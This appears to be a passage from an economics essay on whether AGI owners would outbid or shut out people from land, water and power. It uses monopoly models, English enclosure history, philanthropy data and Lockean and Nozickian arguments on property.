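A solar plant selling power to a data center brings in far more money from the same land. *Land requirements for utility-scale PV* (2022), a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory study, measured the area of solar plants on satellite images to calculate how much electricity each produced per hectare. Plants whose panels follow the sun produced 970 megawatt-hours per hectare a year, as DP Tribune reports. Solar power under long-term contracts cost an average of $64.23 per megawatt-hour in the third quarter of 2026, according to Penrod (2026), in *Solar PPA prices jump 5% in Q3, mainly on new trade tariffs*. At that price,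 a hectare brings in about $62,300 a year, or 158 times the farm rent.

These are averages, and a particular data center might pay more or less. The price comes from an index of developers' offers on LevelTen Energy's marketplace, so it doesn't show what buyers agreed to pay. The Berkeley Lab study covers plants built through 2019, and newer ones probably produce more electricity per hectare.

The developer can't offer the landowner the full $62,300, because most of it has to pay for panels, wiring, finance and upkeep. If those costs came to 95%, about $3,100 would be left for the land, or eight times what the farmer pays. The farmer could match the bid only if they came to more than 99.3%. A resident of the imaginary town with $1,000 a year could rent two and a half hectares at the farm price, but only a third of a hectare at $3,100.

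Sale prices show a similar gap in places where developers want to build. Willison (2026) quotes the writer Andy Masley, who says a data-center company paid ten times the agricultural value for a mediocre hay field in Loudoun County, Virginia. In Indiana, land moving out of farming was worth an average of $27,260 an acre in June 2026, compared with $12,121 for average farmland, according to Purdue University (2026). Buyers want much of that Indiana land for purposes other than AI.

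Yet farming hasn't disappeared, mainly because these buyers want so little land. Masley says that between 2000 and 2024 US farmers sold 77 times as much land as all data centers will occupy in 2028, and grew more food than ever on what was left. His comparison doesn't include the solar plants that might power the data centers, and those plants need much more land than the buildings. But the high bids haven't spread to farmland in general. Average cropland rent fell by a dollar an acre in 2026, although Powell (2026) notes that energy projects and other development are adding to the pressure on land markets in some areas.

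A solar developer also needs a permit and a power line with room for more electricity, so developers never bid on most land. The gap between what developers and farmers can pay also tends to narrow as more land goes to solar. Solar plants in one region all produce at about the same time of day, so each new one lowers the price the others can get. Each farm that closes makes crops a little scarcer, which raises the rent the remaining farmers can pay. If enough land went to solar, food would become expensive enough for farmers to outbid developers for some of it.

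That protects people only if they can pay for the food. Today, a shortage of wheat quickly raises its price because almost everyone has some income. The townspeople have almost nothing to bid with, so their hunger would hardly affect the price of wheat or the rent on a wheat field.

The solar bid could also become much higher. In the town example, a machine does an hour of work for one dollar. If it draws one kilowatt, the electricity costs about 6 cents and most of the rest pays for chips and robots. If this hardware became almost free while an hour of work still sold for a dollar, AI owners would bid up the price of a kilowatt-hour toward a dollar, and the hectare's yearly income would rise from $62,300 toward $970,000. The price of machine work would probably fall too, so $970,000 is an upper limit for the example. Smith cares so much about whether chips stay scarce because expensive chips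 leave owners with less to spend on power and land.

### Horses, a river and famines

Critics of the comparative-advantage argument often bring up horses. Tabarrok (2025), in *What About The Horses?*, says this was one of the most common responses to his argument that AGI would not make human labor worthless. Horses kept a comparative advantage in pulling things after the motor car arrived, but there are now 40% fewer of them worldwide than in 1890, and 90% fewer in Europe, according to *On comparative advantage and AGI*.

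Smith accepts the comparison up to a point. He says that feed became cheaper over time, but that horses lost city land for stables and the time of the people who looked after them, both of which had become more valuable in other uses. Something similar might happen to the town, where cheap insulin and tools would be little help if the land under the houses were worth more as something else.

The comparison fails on ownership, because horses could not own land. When city land rose in value, the stable owner got the money. A person who owns an acre is in the stable owner's position, and in the wheat example her income rises fivefold. Horses also couldn't vote or set up an economy of their own, and their owners decided whether they would breed. The parallel is therefore closest for people with no property and no political voice.

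Smith's second example is the Colorado River. Agribusiness uses most of its water, he writes, and households nearby sometimes run short, because market forces send local resources to rich people far away. Living beside a river doesn't entitle anyone to its water, but market forces don't explain well who gets it. Water law in the western US mostly favors whoever claimed the water first, and irrigation districts hold many of the oldest claims. Cities would often pay more for the water than farmers earn by using it, and some have paid farmers to leave land unplanted. So old legal rights, rather than the highest bids, largely determine who gets the river's water. An AI owner might have to buy out such a right, and a town would be much safer if it held one. A town without one could run short whether water went to the oldest claims or the highest bidders.

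The famines in India in the late 19th century are a closer match. Smith says that growing cash crops is thought to have made one of them worse. During the famine of 1876–78, which killed at least five million people, merchants also kept exporting grain. They did so because buyers elsewhere could pay and many of the hungry could not, not because they wanted anyone to starve. Drought left farm laborers without work, so they lost their wages just as food prices rose. The town could likewise lose its income to machines while the machines' owners bid up the prices of what it needs to buy.

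It is hard to say how many of the deaths were due to exports or cash crops, because the harvests had failed and the colonial government gave very little relief. AGI, by contrast, would produce far more than before, so feeding everyone would take only a small part of the output. But in the wheat example, having enough food in total did not protect the landless. Indian laborers in 1877 also had no vote with which to stop the exports or demand relief, and the colonial government chose not to interfere with the grain trade.

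## The view that owners would withhold inputs on purpose

Some people expect AI owners to refuse land, water or power even to people who could pay, because the owners would gain by it. That would be worse than what the merchants who exported grain from India in 1877 did, since they would have sold it to anyone with the money. Economists, mostly studying disputes between companies, have found that a seller gains by refusing a customer only in fairly special circumstances. But people can also lose access when a government changes who owns something, as English villagers did when Parliament enclosed their common land.

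### How a monopolist leaves buyers out

An owner who wants to sell can still shut people out. Suppose one company owns the only water supply in a district. If it charges *P* dollars a week, *Q* thousand households sign up, where *P* = 10 − *Q*. Each household costs the company $2 a week to serve. If many companies competed, they would push the price down to $2, and 8,000 households would have water.

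The monopolist makes more profit by charging $6. It then serves 4,000 households and makes $4 on each, or $16,000 a week. To sign up another 1,000, it would have to cut everyone's price to $5, and its profit would fall to $15,000. So half the households that would have had water under competition go without, although nearly all of them would pay more than it costs to serve them. They need water as much as the others do, but many are probably poorer.

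The monopolist would still restrict supply if robots made water cheaper to provide. If the cost fell from $2 to nothing, it would charge $5 and serve 5,000 households, while competing companies would supply 10,000 for free. If the monopolist knew the most that each household would pay and could charge exactly that, it would serve every household whose payment covered the cost of supply. With the original $2 cost, it would then supply all 8,000 households and earn $32,000, but each household would pay so much that the water was barely worth buying.

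### When refusing pays better than a high price

A monopolist that refuses a household's offer of $6 a week gives up $4 of weekly profit, so it needs some other reason to refuse. The Chicago School, a group of economists and lawyers skeptical of much antitrust enforcement, argued that such reasons are rare even when the customer is another business.

*Tying, Bundled Discounts, and the Death of the Single Monopoly Profit Theory* (Elhauge, 2009) illustrates the argument with nuts and bolts. Each costs 10 cents to make, and a company with a monopoly in both would sell a pair for 40 cents, a profit of 20 cents. A company with a monopoly only in nuts can charge 30 cents for a nut while others sell bolts for 10, and make the same 20 cents. If the bolt makers find a way to sell for 5 cents, the nut company can charge 35 and make 25, so it has no reason to drive good bolt makers out of business.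 Similarly, a power company would want a town's bakers to do well, because they could then pay more for electricity.

Elhauge thinks this holds only under five restrictive assumptions. Three are about how much of each product buyers use and whether the same buyers want both. When those fail, the company can gain by bundling its products so that some customers pay more, but it still sells to them. The other two are that the company can't change how much competition it faces in either market. When those fail, it may gain by weakening a rival.

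Hovenkamp (2022), in *The Antitrust Duty to Deal in the Age of Big Tech*, works through an example of such a refusal. A company controls an input that costs 1 to make, and it spends another 1 turning each unit into a product. Demand is *P* = 14 − *Q*, so the company earns 36 on its own. An equally efficient rival wants to buy the input and sell the same product. If the rival gets the input at cost, the two companies together earn only 32, because competition lowers the consumer price. Their joint profit rises with the input price but reaches 36 only at a price of 7, when the rival stops buying. At any lower price, at least one of the companies would be worse off than without the deal, so no deal happens. The company would sell the input at 4 to a buyer that had the same demand for it but was not a competitor.

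A town that only nurses and feeds its own residents is not much of a rival to anyone. If it also used cheap electricity to run its own AI and sold the work to outsiders, it would compete with other sellers of AI services. If the power company's owner were one of those sellers, the owner might still supply the town with electricity for lighting but refuse to supply its servers.

Owners can also refuse some buyers to protect what others will pay. In *A Primer on Foreclosure*, Rey and Tirole (2006) give the example of a patent holder that sells licenses. After selling one license, it can make more money by selling a second, but that lowers the value of the first. Buyers expect this and offer less from the start. In the water example, suppose the company sold through resellers who couldn't see each other's contracts. By Rey and Tirole's reasoning, its profit would drop from $16,000 to about $14,200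 with two resellers and about $5,300 with ten. It could restore the $16,000 profit by dealing with only one. It would then turn away a town cooperative that wanted to handle its own water distribution, although the cooperative's members could still buy water at $6.

Fumagalli and Motta show in *Dynamic Vertical Foreclosure* that a company may give up current profit by refusing to supply an efficient rival, because the rival then misses the sales it needs to become established. By the same reasoning, an owner could refuse to supply a town that was not yet a threat but might become one.

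An owner may also fear what a buyer would do with the input. Fertilizer can be used to make bombs, and AI companies already limit access to some models because users might do harm with them. Payment doesn't solve this problem, but supervision might.

Owners might also withhold inputs to gain political leverage. A company that wants a permit or land could threaten to cut off a town's water until the town gives in. The threat is useful only while the town has something the company wants. If the town's votes and permits stopped mattering, the company would have no reason to make the threat, but the town would also have lost its best means of bargaining.

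An owner might refuse to serve a town that has too little to offer in return. Suppose a water main costs $3 million a year to run and the residents can spend at most $2 million on water. The owner would refuse to supply them to avoid losing $1 million a year, and would gain nothing else from their going without. AGI would strengthen this motive more than any other, because most people would no longer have valuable work to offer. It is also the easiest motive to overcome, since a subsidy of a little over $1 million a year would make the town worth serving.

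### What has to hold together

For owners to gain by withholding something essential from people who can pay, four conditions must all hold. Owners must be so few that one of them, or a cartel, controls the supply. Buyers must have no tolerable substitute, excluding them must be cheap, and the owners must have a motive like those above.

The number of owners matters even if they never undercut each other aggressively. In the water example, suppose identical companies each decide how many households to serve, taking the others' numbers as given. Hovenkamp uses the same model of competition.

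| Companies | Weekly price | Households served |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $6.00 | 4,000 |
| 2 | $4.67 | 5,333 |
| 5 | $3.33 | 6,667 |
| 20 | $2.38 | 7,619 |

Five companies could form a cartel and go back to charging $6. Each would serve 800 households and earn $3,200 a week. But a company that broke the agreement and served 2,400 households would earn $5,760, even though the price would fall to $4.40. Cartels therefore last only if the members can watch one another and punish cheating, which is easier with five members than with 20. More sellers would also do little to help the town with the $3 million water main, because any seller would lose money by serving it.

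Even an inferior substitute limits what the owner can do. If households could collect and filter rainwater for $3 a week, the company could not charge more than that, and 7,000 of them would have water. A backup that costs $9 a week would help very few people. Rey and Tirole find that an owner who competes with its own buyers will often sell them a limited amount if they would otherwise turn to an inferior input. So a town with a poor backup may get some supply even from an owner who would prefer to have no rivals.

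The cost of keeping people out depends on the input. Closing a valve costs almost nothing, but keeping people off thousands of acres of open land takes fences and guards. If that costs more than the owner gains, it isn't worth doing. Machines could make guarding much cheaper, so today's costs may be a poor guide to future ones.

If only the motive is missing, people still face the monopoly price. Water pipes and power lines already meet the other three conditions in many towns, which is a large part of why governments regulate what utilities charge. Owners rarely refuse to serve paying households, because they would usually lose money by doing so.

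### Enclosure in England

In 1750, the land in over a third of English parishes was not private property in the modern sense, according to an essay from the Hoover Institution. Farmers owned strips scattered across large open fields. Villagers also had the right to use the fields and the common land, for example to graze a cow after the harvest or cut turf for fuel. Enclosure replaced the strips with compact private farms and abolished these rights.

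*The Economic Effects of the English Parliamentary Enclosures* (Heldring, Robinson and Vollmer, 2024) describes the legal process for enclosing land. Enclosing a whole parish had previously required every landowner to agree. From the 18th century, Parliament would approve an enclosure if the owners of roughly three-quarters of the land by value supported it, so a few large owners could overrule dozens of small ones. Supporters petitioned Parliament with a draft bill and posted notices on the church door. If a committee of members of Parliament was satisfied and the bill passed, commissioners heard claims and divided up the land. Parliament passed 5,383 of these acts.

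*The Village Labourer*, a 1911 history by J. L. and Barbara Hammond, names three groups that lost by enclosure. Small farmers received land but had to pay for lawyers, surveyors and fences. Heldring and colleagues cite an average cost of at least £12 an acre. At that rate, a farmer with 20 acres owed £240, almost five times what such a farm earned in a year. Many could not borrow that much and had to sell. Fencing cost small farmers more per acre because small plots need more fence for their size. A square one-acre plot needs about 280 yards of fence, ten times as much per acre as a square field of 100 acres.

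Cottagers who rented their homes often got nothing, because the compensation for their grazing rights went to the landlord. Squatters who had settled on the common less than 20 years earlier seldom got more than the chance to buy their own plots. Arthur Young, an agricultural writer who had campaigned for enclosure, came to think that the poor could fairly complain, "I had a cow and an Act of Parliament has taken it from me." In 1800 he collected details on 37 enclosed parishes and found only 12 where laborers had not been harmed, according to *The Industrial Revolution*, a history of the period.

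Historians still dispute how many people this affected. *Parliamentary Enclosure and the Emergence of an English Agricultural Proletariat* (2001) examines ten settlements in the Midlands and finds that most laborers there had no common rights to lose. Humphries, in *Enclosures, Common Rights, and Women*, argues that common rights were worth a good deal to working families, and that women and children used them most. Both could be right, since few laborers in some villages had these rights, but the rights were valuable to those who did. *The Village Labourer* also cites an inquiry which found that cottagers had often kept cows without a legal right and received nothing when the practice ended.

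The gain in output is equally hard to measure. A simple comparison shows yields only 3% higher in parishes that Parliament had enclosed, according to a research brief from the Cato Institute. This comparison is misleading because parishes that had already enclosed by agreement had less to gain from an act. Heldring and colleagues instead used how often Parliament approved petitions from nearby parishes. A high approval rate made enclosure more likely for reasons that had little to do with a parish's own soil. They estimated that enclosure raised wheat yields by 45% and the Gini coefficient for land by 0.22, compared with an average of 0.74.

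Those figures apply to parishes that might or might not have been enclosed. For the average parish, the estimated effect on yields is 75% to 78% smaller, at about 10% or 11%. The economic historian Robert Allen earlier found an increase of 1.9%. Researchers agree more that small owners fared badly. The Cato brief cites research showing that their number fell 21% in Northamptonshire parishes after enclosure and did not change in parishes that stayed open.

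### Do large gains override property?

*Biological humans and the rising tide of AI*, a forum post, argues that "property rights get trampled" when the efficiency gains are large enough, citing enclosure and the displacement of nomads by farmers. It is about AI systems taking resources from humans, but the reasoning would also apply to human owners of AI.

Enclosure only partly supports this. Heldring and colleagues report that most scholars now find little corruption in the process, although Karl Marx called it robbery and the historian E. P. Thompson called it class robbery under rules that property owners had made. Commissioners generally respected formal titles, and those who lost out without compensation mostly relied on custom, tenancies or undocumented claims. The nomads also had no title that the farmers' governments recognized. These precedents are therefore more worrying for people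 who depend on access without formal title than for people with a deed.

Owners also overrode common rights where enclosure brought little gain. Otmoor was a marshy common of about 4,000 acres near Oxford, where even landless villagers could graze geese. Parliament enclosed it in 1815 at a cost of between £20,000 and £30,000, which was more than the land was worth. Much of the land afterwards yielded barely enough to pay for seed and labor. The promoters evidently expected better, but to go ahead they needed only the hope of gain and the ability to get the bill through Parliament.

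Large gains can also make it easier to pay people. In the wheat example, a person working by hand grows 10 sacks on an acre that is worth 50 to an owner of machines. If there is only one such owner, he can offer her 11 sacks a year, and she is better off accepting. Taking her acre by force would save him only those 11 sacks, minus the cost of the force. If several owners bid against each other, her rent rises toward 50 sacks, but so does the saving from seizing her land, so she depends more on the courts to protect it.

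Enclosure was hard to enforce at Otmoor. In September 1830, about a thousand people marched around its seven-mile boundary and destroyed the fences. Cavalry arrested 44 of them, but a crowd in Oxford freed them. In 1832 the magistrates were still asking for soldiers, and they wanted the units changed often in case the troops grew friendly with the villagers. Robot guards would not sympathize with villagers unless someone designed them to. But most enclosures met little recorded violence. Wall (2026), in *Reconsidering women's role in enclosure protest*, found about 150 enclosure riots between 1710 and 1830, few compared with the more than 5,000 enclosure acts, although smaller protests may have left no record.

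AGI would remove one old motive for taking land, which was to push people into working for wages. The promoters of the Otmoor enclosure complained that keeping geese had given the poor "a dislike to honest labour." Villagers who lost their commons depended more on wages, which suited farmers who wanted workers. An AI owner would not need people's labour, so he would also have less reason to care whether they were fit to work.

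### Would the strong be at risk too?

The economist Robin Hanson expects property rights to survive because the strong need them too, a view the forum post reports but rejects. The argument is that AI owners would hold their data centers and mines under the same laws as a villager who owns a field. If a court let one of them take her field, the others would worry that their own property could be next. They would spend more on guarding what they had and less on building. An owner who is strong today might also be weak in ten years, and would want the rules to be firm by then.

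The post's answer is that the strong have much less to gain from robbing one another than from robbing the weak. A landowner who enclosed another landowner's estate would get land that was already being used efficiently. So the powerful could take from the weak without going on to fight one another.

The enclosure of Otmoor is a small case that supports the post. When the bill came before Parliament in 1815, the Duke of Marlborough and the Earl of Abingdon both petitioned against it, and the committee amended it to satisfy them. Alexander Croke, another substantial landowner, also got changes. When the cottagers and small landholders of four parishes then asked for a hearing, the House of Commons set their petition aside and passed the bill the same day. Lord Abingdon received about 750 acres. Some cottagers could not pay their share of the costs and sold their allotments for £5 each.

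This did not put the great landowners' own estates at risk. The rules weighted votes by land value and based compensation on legal title, so a duke could be confident that they would never be used against him. At Louth in Lincolnshire, the tithe-owners took more than a third of the land, and the other owners had to pay for fencing it. One of them was Ann Metcalf, whose share was 14 perches, less than a tenth of an acre. A modern land tax could have a similar effect without anyone seizing anything. In the earlier example of a 1% tax on an acre's market value, every owner paid the same rate, but only the one who farmed by hand had to give up her entire harvest.

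English villagers also had few legal ways to resist. Less than 10% of the population could vote, and about 85% of elections were uncontested. France began dividing its village commons in 1792, but according to *The Village Labourer*, this harmed the poor so much that strong opposition led the government to suspend the policy in 1796 and forbid it a year later. The strong may therefore leave the weak alone for political reasons, even when they don't need to do so to keep their own property secure.

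Hanson's argument is strongest when small and large holders own the same thing. If a resident owns ten shares in an AI company and its largest investor owns ten million of the same class, a court could hardly cancel the resident's shares without alarming the investor. It could much more easily cancel a tenant's lease or a customary right to river water, because large owners don't hold their wealth in that form. The argument doesn't apply to people without property, since AI owners could respect every property right and still refuse to supply them.

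## The view that generosity or moral duty would keep access open

People who own nothing would have to live on what AI owners gave them. Some writers think that would be more than enough, because in a very rich economy a handful of kind owners could support everyone with a tiny share of what the machines produce. A separate philosophical tradition holds that people who take land and water out of common use owe something to those they shut out, whether or not they feel generous.

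### The price of supporting everyone

The economist Bryan Caplan appealed to generosity in a 2011 Econlib post. He was replying to the blogger Matt Yglesias, who had argued that if robots did the work, socialism would be the right way to share the proceeds. Caplan wrote that robot owners would resist losing their property, perhaps by force, and that nobody needed to take it. The economy would be so productive that a person with even token assets would be rich by today's standards, and "a slight charitable impulse in the better-off" would make everyone else rich too. He thought the welfare state might then be obsolete.

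Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, is more cautious. In *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, he replies to an essay by Rudolf Laine on how AGI could freeze inequality in place. He allows that a little redistribution plus private charity might let the poor "live like kings", but he links to what he calls a strong objection. He isn't counting on charity alone, since he thinks governments may well step in.

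Suppose that food, housing, power and basic medicine cost $5,000 per person a year, which is more than many people live on today but far less than a typical American spends. World output is roughly $15,000 per person, so supporting all 8 billion people at that level would now take a third of it. That share shrinks as the economy grows, if the basics stay at the same price. Output grows tenfold in 78 years at 3% a year, and in nine years at 30%.

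One of Caplan's readers objected that land rent would rise steeply in such a world, and that people need land to live. The last column of the table allows for this by assuming that $1,000 of the $5,000 is spent on land and energy, and that their prices rise as fast as output, as rent did in the wheat example.

| World output compared with today | Output per person | Cost of the basics if prices stay the same | Cost if land and energy prices rise with output |
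|---|---|---|---|
| Same | $15,000 | 33% of output | 33% of output |
| 10 times | $150,000 | 3.3% | 9.3% |
| 100 times | $1.5 million | 0.33% | 6.9% |
| 1,000 times | $15 million | 0.033% | 6.7% |

Caplan is right if prices stay the same. Once output has grown a thousandfold, an owner who received 1% of the world's income could support all of humanity with 3.3% of his income. But if land and energy prices rise as fast as output, the cost never drops below about 6.7% of output, and the same owner could cover only 15% of it even if he gave away his entire income. Lending people his own land instead of paying their rent wouldn't save him anything, because he would give up the income he could have earned by using the land for machines.

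Another reader answered that people are far from running out of land and could live in taller buildings. If so, rents would rise more slowly than output, and the true cost would be between the figures in the two columns.

Americans gave $617 billion to charity in 2025, according to Canelakes (2026) in *'Voluntary, revocable'*. That is about 2% of US output, and much of it went to churches and universities. If the whole world gave at that rate and spent all of it on the basics, charity could cover everyone once output had grown about 17-fold. But if land and energy prices rose as fast as output, charity would never be able to cover everyone.

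### What the richest people give now

America's 1,135 billionaires had a combined $5.7 trillion in 2025, according to Fortune (2025). That would have paid for the world's basic needs for about seven weeks. Today's rich couldn't afford to do what Caplan describes, so they can't be said to have refused. Their record is still a useful guide to how much people give away as their fortunes grow.

Bill Gates and Warren Buffett launched the Giving Pledge in 2010. Its signers promise to give away at least half of their wealth, in life or at death. The Institute for Policy Studies, in *New Report “Giving Pledge at 15” by the Charity Reform Initiative* (2025), found that of the 57 American individuals, couples and families who signed in 2010, only one living couple had given away half. The other living signers can still keep the pledge, since they may wait until they die. Of the 22 signers who had died,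 only 8 had given away half, even counting their estates. The 32 original signers who were still billionaires were nearly four times as rich as when they signed.

About 80% of what the original signers gave went to private foundations, which can take years to pass it on. The figure for signers who have died is hard to dismiss, even though the institute campaigns for heavier taxes on large fortunes and so has a stake in the findings.

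Several AI owners have signed the Giving Pledge, including Larry Ellison in 2010, Elon Musk in 2012 and Sam Altman in 2024 (Jacobin, *What the Giving Pledge Really Gave Us*, 2025). Musk's foundation gave away nearly $400 million in 2025, about 0.05% of his wealth (Tronco, *Elon Musk spends about an hour a week*, 2026). That would support nearly 80,000 people at $5,000 each, but more than three-quarters of the money went to a nonprofit that Musk set up to run a school in Texas.

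Elon Musk regards his cars, rockets and social network as his contribution to humanity, and has agreed that many charities are a net negative for the world, according to The Economist's *La falsa beneficenza di Elon Musk* (2026). An AI owner could sincerely hold the same view and never pay for other people's essential services, such as water.

Caplan's argument doesn't need every owner to be generous, though, and a few people give on a large scale. According to Forbes figures in Fortune (2026), George Soros has given away 76% of his fortune, and Warren Buffett has given away 30% of his, more than $60 billion. MacKenzie Scott accounted for a third of the $19.2 billion in very large American gifts in 2025, according to a headline in *Philanthropy leader at Warren Buffett and Bill Gates’ Giving Pledge* (Fore, 2026).

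Relying on a few people like these has its own problems. Milton Friedman pointed out in *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962) that someone who dislikes poverty is just as pleased when another person pays to relieve it, so each may hold back, hoping others will give. Giving also slows the growth of a fortune. If two owners start equally rich and earn the same return, but one gives away 1% of her wealth every year, after a century she will have 37% as much as the other. She could still be giving far more than at the start, but people who don't give would own a growing share of the land and machines.

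### What AI founders have promised

Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the company's November 2026 IPO price. Chief executive Dario Amodei explained his reason in a letter quoted by Fortune (2026), where he warned of "a level of wealth concentration that will break society."

In its filing for investors, the company describes the pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, Canelakes reports. The founders have not decided how much they will give, when, or to whom.

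The company has gone further by putting 5% of its own shares, worth about $74 billion a few days after the listing, into a Public Benefit Fund. The fund might make "direct distributions to specific populations", according to Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), and the board may add another 2% of the company for every 50% rise in its value. If each 50% rise is measured from the last, a hundredfold rise would allow 11 additions and bring the fund to about 27% of the company. This is a sensible design for a world with AGI, because the fund would be largest when people needed it most. But the board can decline to add anything, and Anthropic owns the fund outright. The founders keep 50.1% of the votes in the company, according to a Reuters report reposted as Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026).

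Employees have also pledged shares, and the company matches their pledges. With the founders' pledges, the total is roughly $256 billion. Invested at 4%, that would buy the basics indefinitely for about 2 million people, or one person in 4,000. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) includes a widely read estimate that leading US AI companies could add $37 billion or more a year in giving, enough for 7.4 million people. In *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, Olson (2026) expects the listings of Anthropic and OpenAI to create the largest charitable organizations in the world. These organizations would still be far too small to support everyone unless the shares rose enormously.

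In *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership* (2026), Alexander assumes that AI owners might share what they have. He notes that Amodei has pledged to give 10% of his wealth to people less fortunate, and jokes that in the worst case the reader will own a moon in one of Amodei's galaxies. His premise, like Caplan's, is that 10% of a large enough fortune is plenty for everybody.

OpenAI's history is a reason for doubt, because the company wrote its promise to share profits into its legal structure and later changed it anyway. Early investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, and anything beyond that would go to a nonprofit. If they had invested $10 billion and the company eventually earned $100 trillion, investors would have received $1 trillion and the nonprofit the other $99 trillion. In October 2025 OpenAI removed the cap and left the nonprofit with about 26% of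 the company, which in this example would be worth about $26 trillion. That is still a huge sum, but the public loses most from the change if profits are enormous, which is the case the cap was meant for. The people who might one day have lived on the money had no say in the new arrangement, though the attorneys general of California and Delaware did.

### A gift and a right

A town that receives free electricity from a kind owner may be as comfortable as one that owns a power plant, but it could lose that electricity if the owner dies, sells the company or decides to support another cause, such as animal welfare. The town can't sue for next year's gift or borrow against it, and residents may hesitate to criticize the owner. They would be in much the same position as the town that closed its clinic because a company offered free diagnosis.

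Some gifts become rights once the owner hands them over. The National's *Anthropic commits 5% stake to 'public benefit fund' amid growing AI backlash* (2026) reports that Musk has promised every child in America one share of SpaceX in 2027. One share wouldn't be enough to live on, but it would be as hard to cancel as the shares of SpaceX's largest investors. A generous owner who wanted a town to be safe after his death would therefore do better to give it a power plant than to supply it with free electricity.

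*Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) describes a *philanthropic equilibrium*, in which gifts might continue even if owners weren't especially kind. Each owner of robots needs the other owners' cooperation, and they cooperate only with owners who make a yearly payment to the rest of the population.

Suppose ten owners each earn $100 billion a year by trading with the other nine, and each gives $5 billion to the public. If the others would refuse to trade with an owner who stopped giving, he would save $5 billion but lose $100 billion, so he keeps giving. This works even if no owner cares about the poor and no law requires the giving.

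But the same threat would support almost any custom, including one of giving nothing. If the ten met and agreed to drop the payment, each would be $5 billion better off and would go on trading as before. The public could not punish them, because it has nothing they need. A crisis could also end the payments. If one owner missed a payment in a bad year and the others decided that cutting him off would cost them too much, everyone would know by the next year that the threat was empty. Trammell and Ho mention both dangers and write that, to their knowledge, "no one proposes relying on it."

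They don't think support for people who can't work is bound to collapse. Developed countries already make large payments to elderly and disabled people, whose labor the market doesn't value much. But those payments come from taxes, and most recipients can vote.

### The waterhole and the drug

If gifts are insecure, it matters whether owners are morally free to refuse to give. The usual starting point is John Locke's *Two Treatises of Government* (1689). Locke argued that people own their labor and can make unowned things their own by working on them, provided that they leave "enough, and as good" for others. Philosophers call this condition the *Lockean proviso*. Someone who drinks from a river meets it, because plenty of water is left for others, but someone who fences off the last good field does not.

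Locke did not think this made all later ownership of land unjust. He wrote that private farming produced so much more that a day laborer in England ate and dressed better than a king in America, where land was plentiful. He also believed that people in extreme need had a right to help. Charity gives everyone "a title to so much out of another's plenty" as will keep him from extreme want if he has no other means to live. He added that an owner may not use another person's need to force him into servitude.

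Robert Nozick dropped this duty of charity in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the best-known philosophical defense of a minimal state, but he kept a version of the proviso. If the proviso required that everyone still be able to claim some land, the person who took the last plot would break it. So would the person before him, who left only one plot, and so on back to the first. Nozick therefore required only that taking something not leave others worse off than if it had stayed open for all to use. An owner who leaves them worse off may keep what he took if he compensates them.

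Even this weak condition limits what owners may do. Under it, nobody may claim the only waterhole in a desert and charge whatever he likes. The same applies to an owner whose waterhole becomes the only one because the others dry up through no fault of his. Nozick makes an exception if the owner's waterhole survived because he took special precautions. The economist Friedrich Hayek, a defender of free markets, had already written that the owner of a spring in an oasis could practice real coercion.

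By contrast, a medical researcher who makes a new drug out of common chemicals may refuse to sell it except on his own terms. Others can still use the same chemicals, and the drug would not exist without him, so his refusal leaves nobody worse off than before.

Nozick's proviso would apply to the land and river around the town as it does to the waterhole, even if an AI company had bought them fairly, a field at a time. Nozick says that every title carries a "historical shadow" of the proviso, so owners may not build up holdings, alone or jointly, that leave others worse off than they would otherwise have been. This applies whether the owners outbid others or deliberately refuse them access. If the company ended up with all the water, it would not be entitled to charge residents whatever the data centers would pay.

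An AI system that diagnoses illness is more like the drug. If its owner won't let the town use it, the residents are no worse off than if nobody had built it. Companies trained such systems on what millions of other people wrote, but everyone can still read that writing. By Nozick's test, training on it takes nothing away, although the writers may have other complaints.

In practice the two cases overlap, because AI runs on land, power and copper. The researcher may keep his drug only because he left enough chemicals for everyone else. If making it used up the whole supply, he would be in the waterhole owner's position. An AI owner could therefore keep her software to herself and still owe the town something for the electricity it uses up.

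Nozick's test is harsher on the town that closed its clinic. He explicitly excludes losses from competition, so a company does not wrong the doctors by drawing away their patients with a free service. If it later withdraws the service, it takes away only what it had made. The residents are worse off than they were ten years earlier, when they had doctors, but under this test they have no claim on the company. The baseline for the test is roughly a no-AGI zone, and the town can no longer return to that.

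### Is "no worse off" enough?

G. A. Cohen, a Marxist philosopher at Oxford, argued in *Self-Ownership, Freedom, and Equality* (1995) that Nozick had set the baseline too low. He imagined two people, A and B, living off land that neither owns. Suppose each grows 5 sacks of wheat a year. A then fences off all the land and organizes the work so well that the land yields 20 sacks. A pays B 5 sacks and keeps 15. B is no worse off than before, so A has satisfied Nozick's condition.

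Cohen objects that this compares A's claim only with a world in which the land stays open. If B had fenced it first, B might have the 15 sacks, and might have run the farm even better. B also has to take orders now, a loss that isn't counted in the wheat. Nozick assumes that nobody owned the land at first. If A and B had owned it jointly, A would have needed B's consent and would have had to offer him a share of the gain.

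AGI makes this objection much more important because, under Nozick's test, whoever claims the land first can keep the entire gain, however large. If machines raised the yield from 20 sacks to 2,000, A could keep 1,995 and B would still have no complaint.

Joint ownership also has serious problems, as Cohen recognized. If everything belongs to everyone and each person has a veto, nobody may even plant a bean without permission from all the others. People would formally own themselves but could do very little. Cohen's criticism of Nozick is more convincing than this alternative, and one can accept the criticism while looking for a middle course.

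### What Paine and George would charge landowners

In *Agrarian Justice* (1797), Thomas Paine argued that the uncultivated earth was the common property of the human race. He thought farmers were entitled to the value they added by cultivating it, but owed everyone else a *ground-rent* for the land itself. He proposed a 10% charge on estates when their owners died, which would pay everyone £15 at the age of 21 and £10 a year from the age of 50. A young couple could use their £30 to buy a cow and the tools to farm a few acres. The payments would go to rich and poor alike, because he was asking for "not charity but a right, not bounty but justice."

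Henry George, an American journalist, went further in *Progress and Poverty* (1879). He argued that poverty persisted in the richest cities because landowners collected the gains from progress as rent. An empty lot in San Francisco, for example, became valuable because other people built a city around it. George proposed letting owners keep their titles and buildings but taxing away the whole rent of the bare land.

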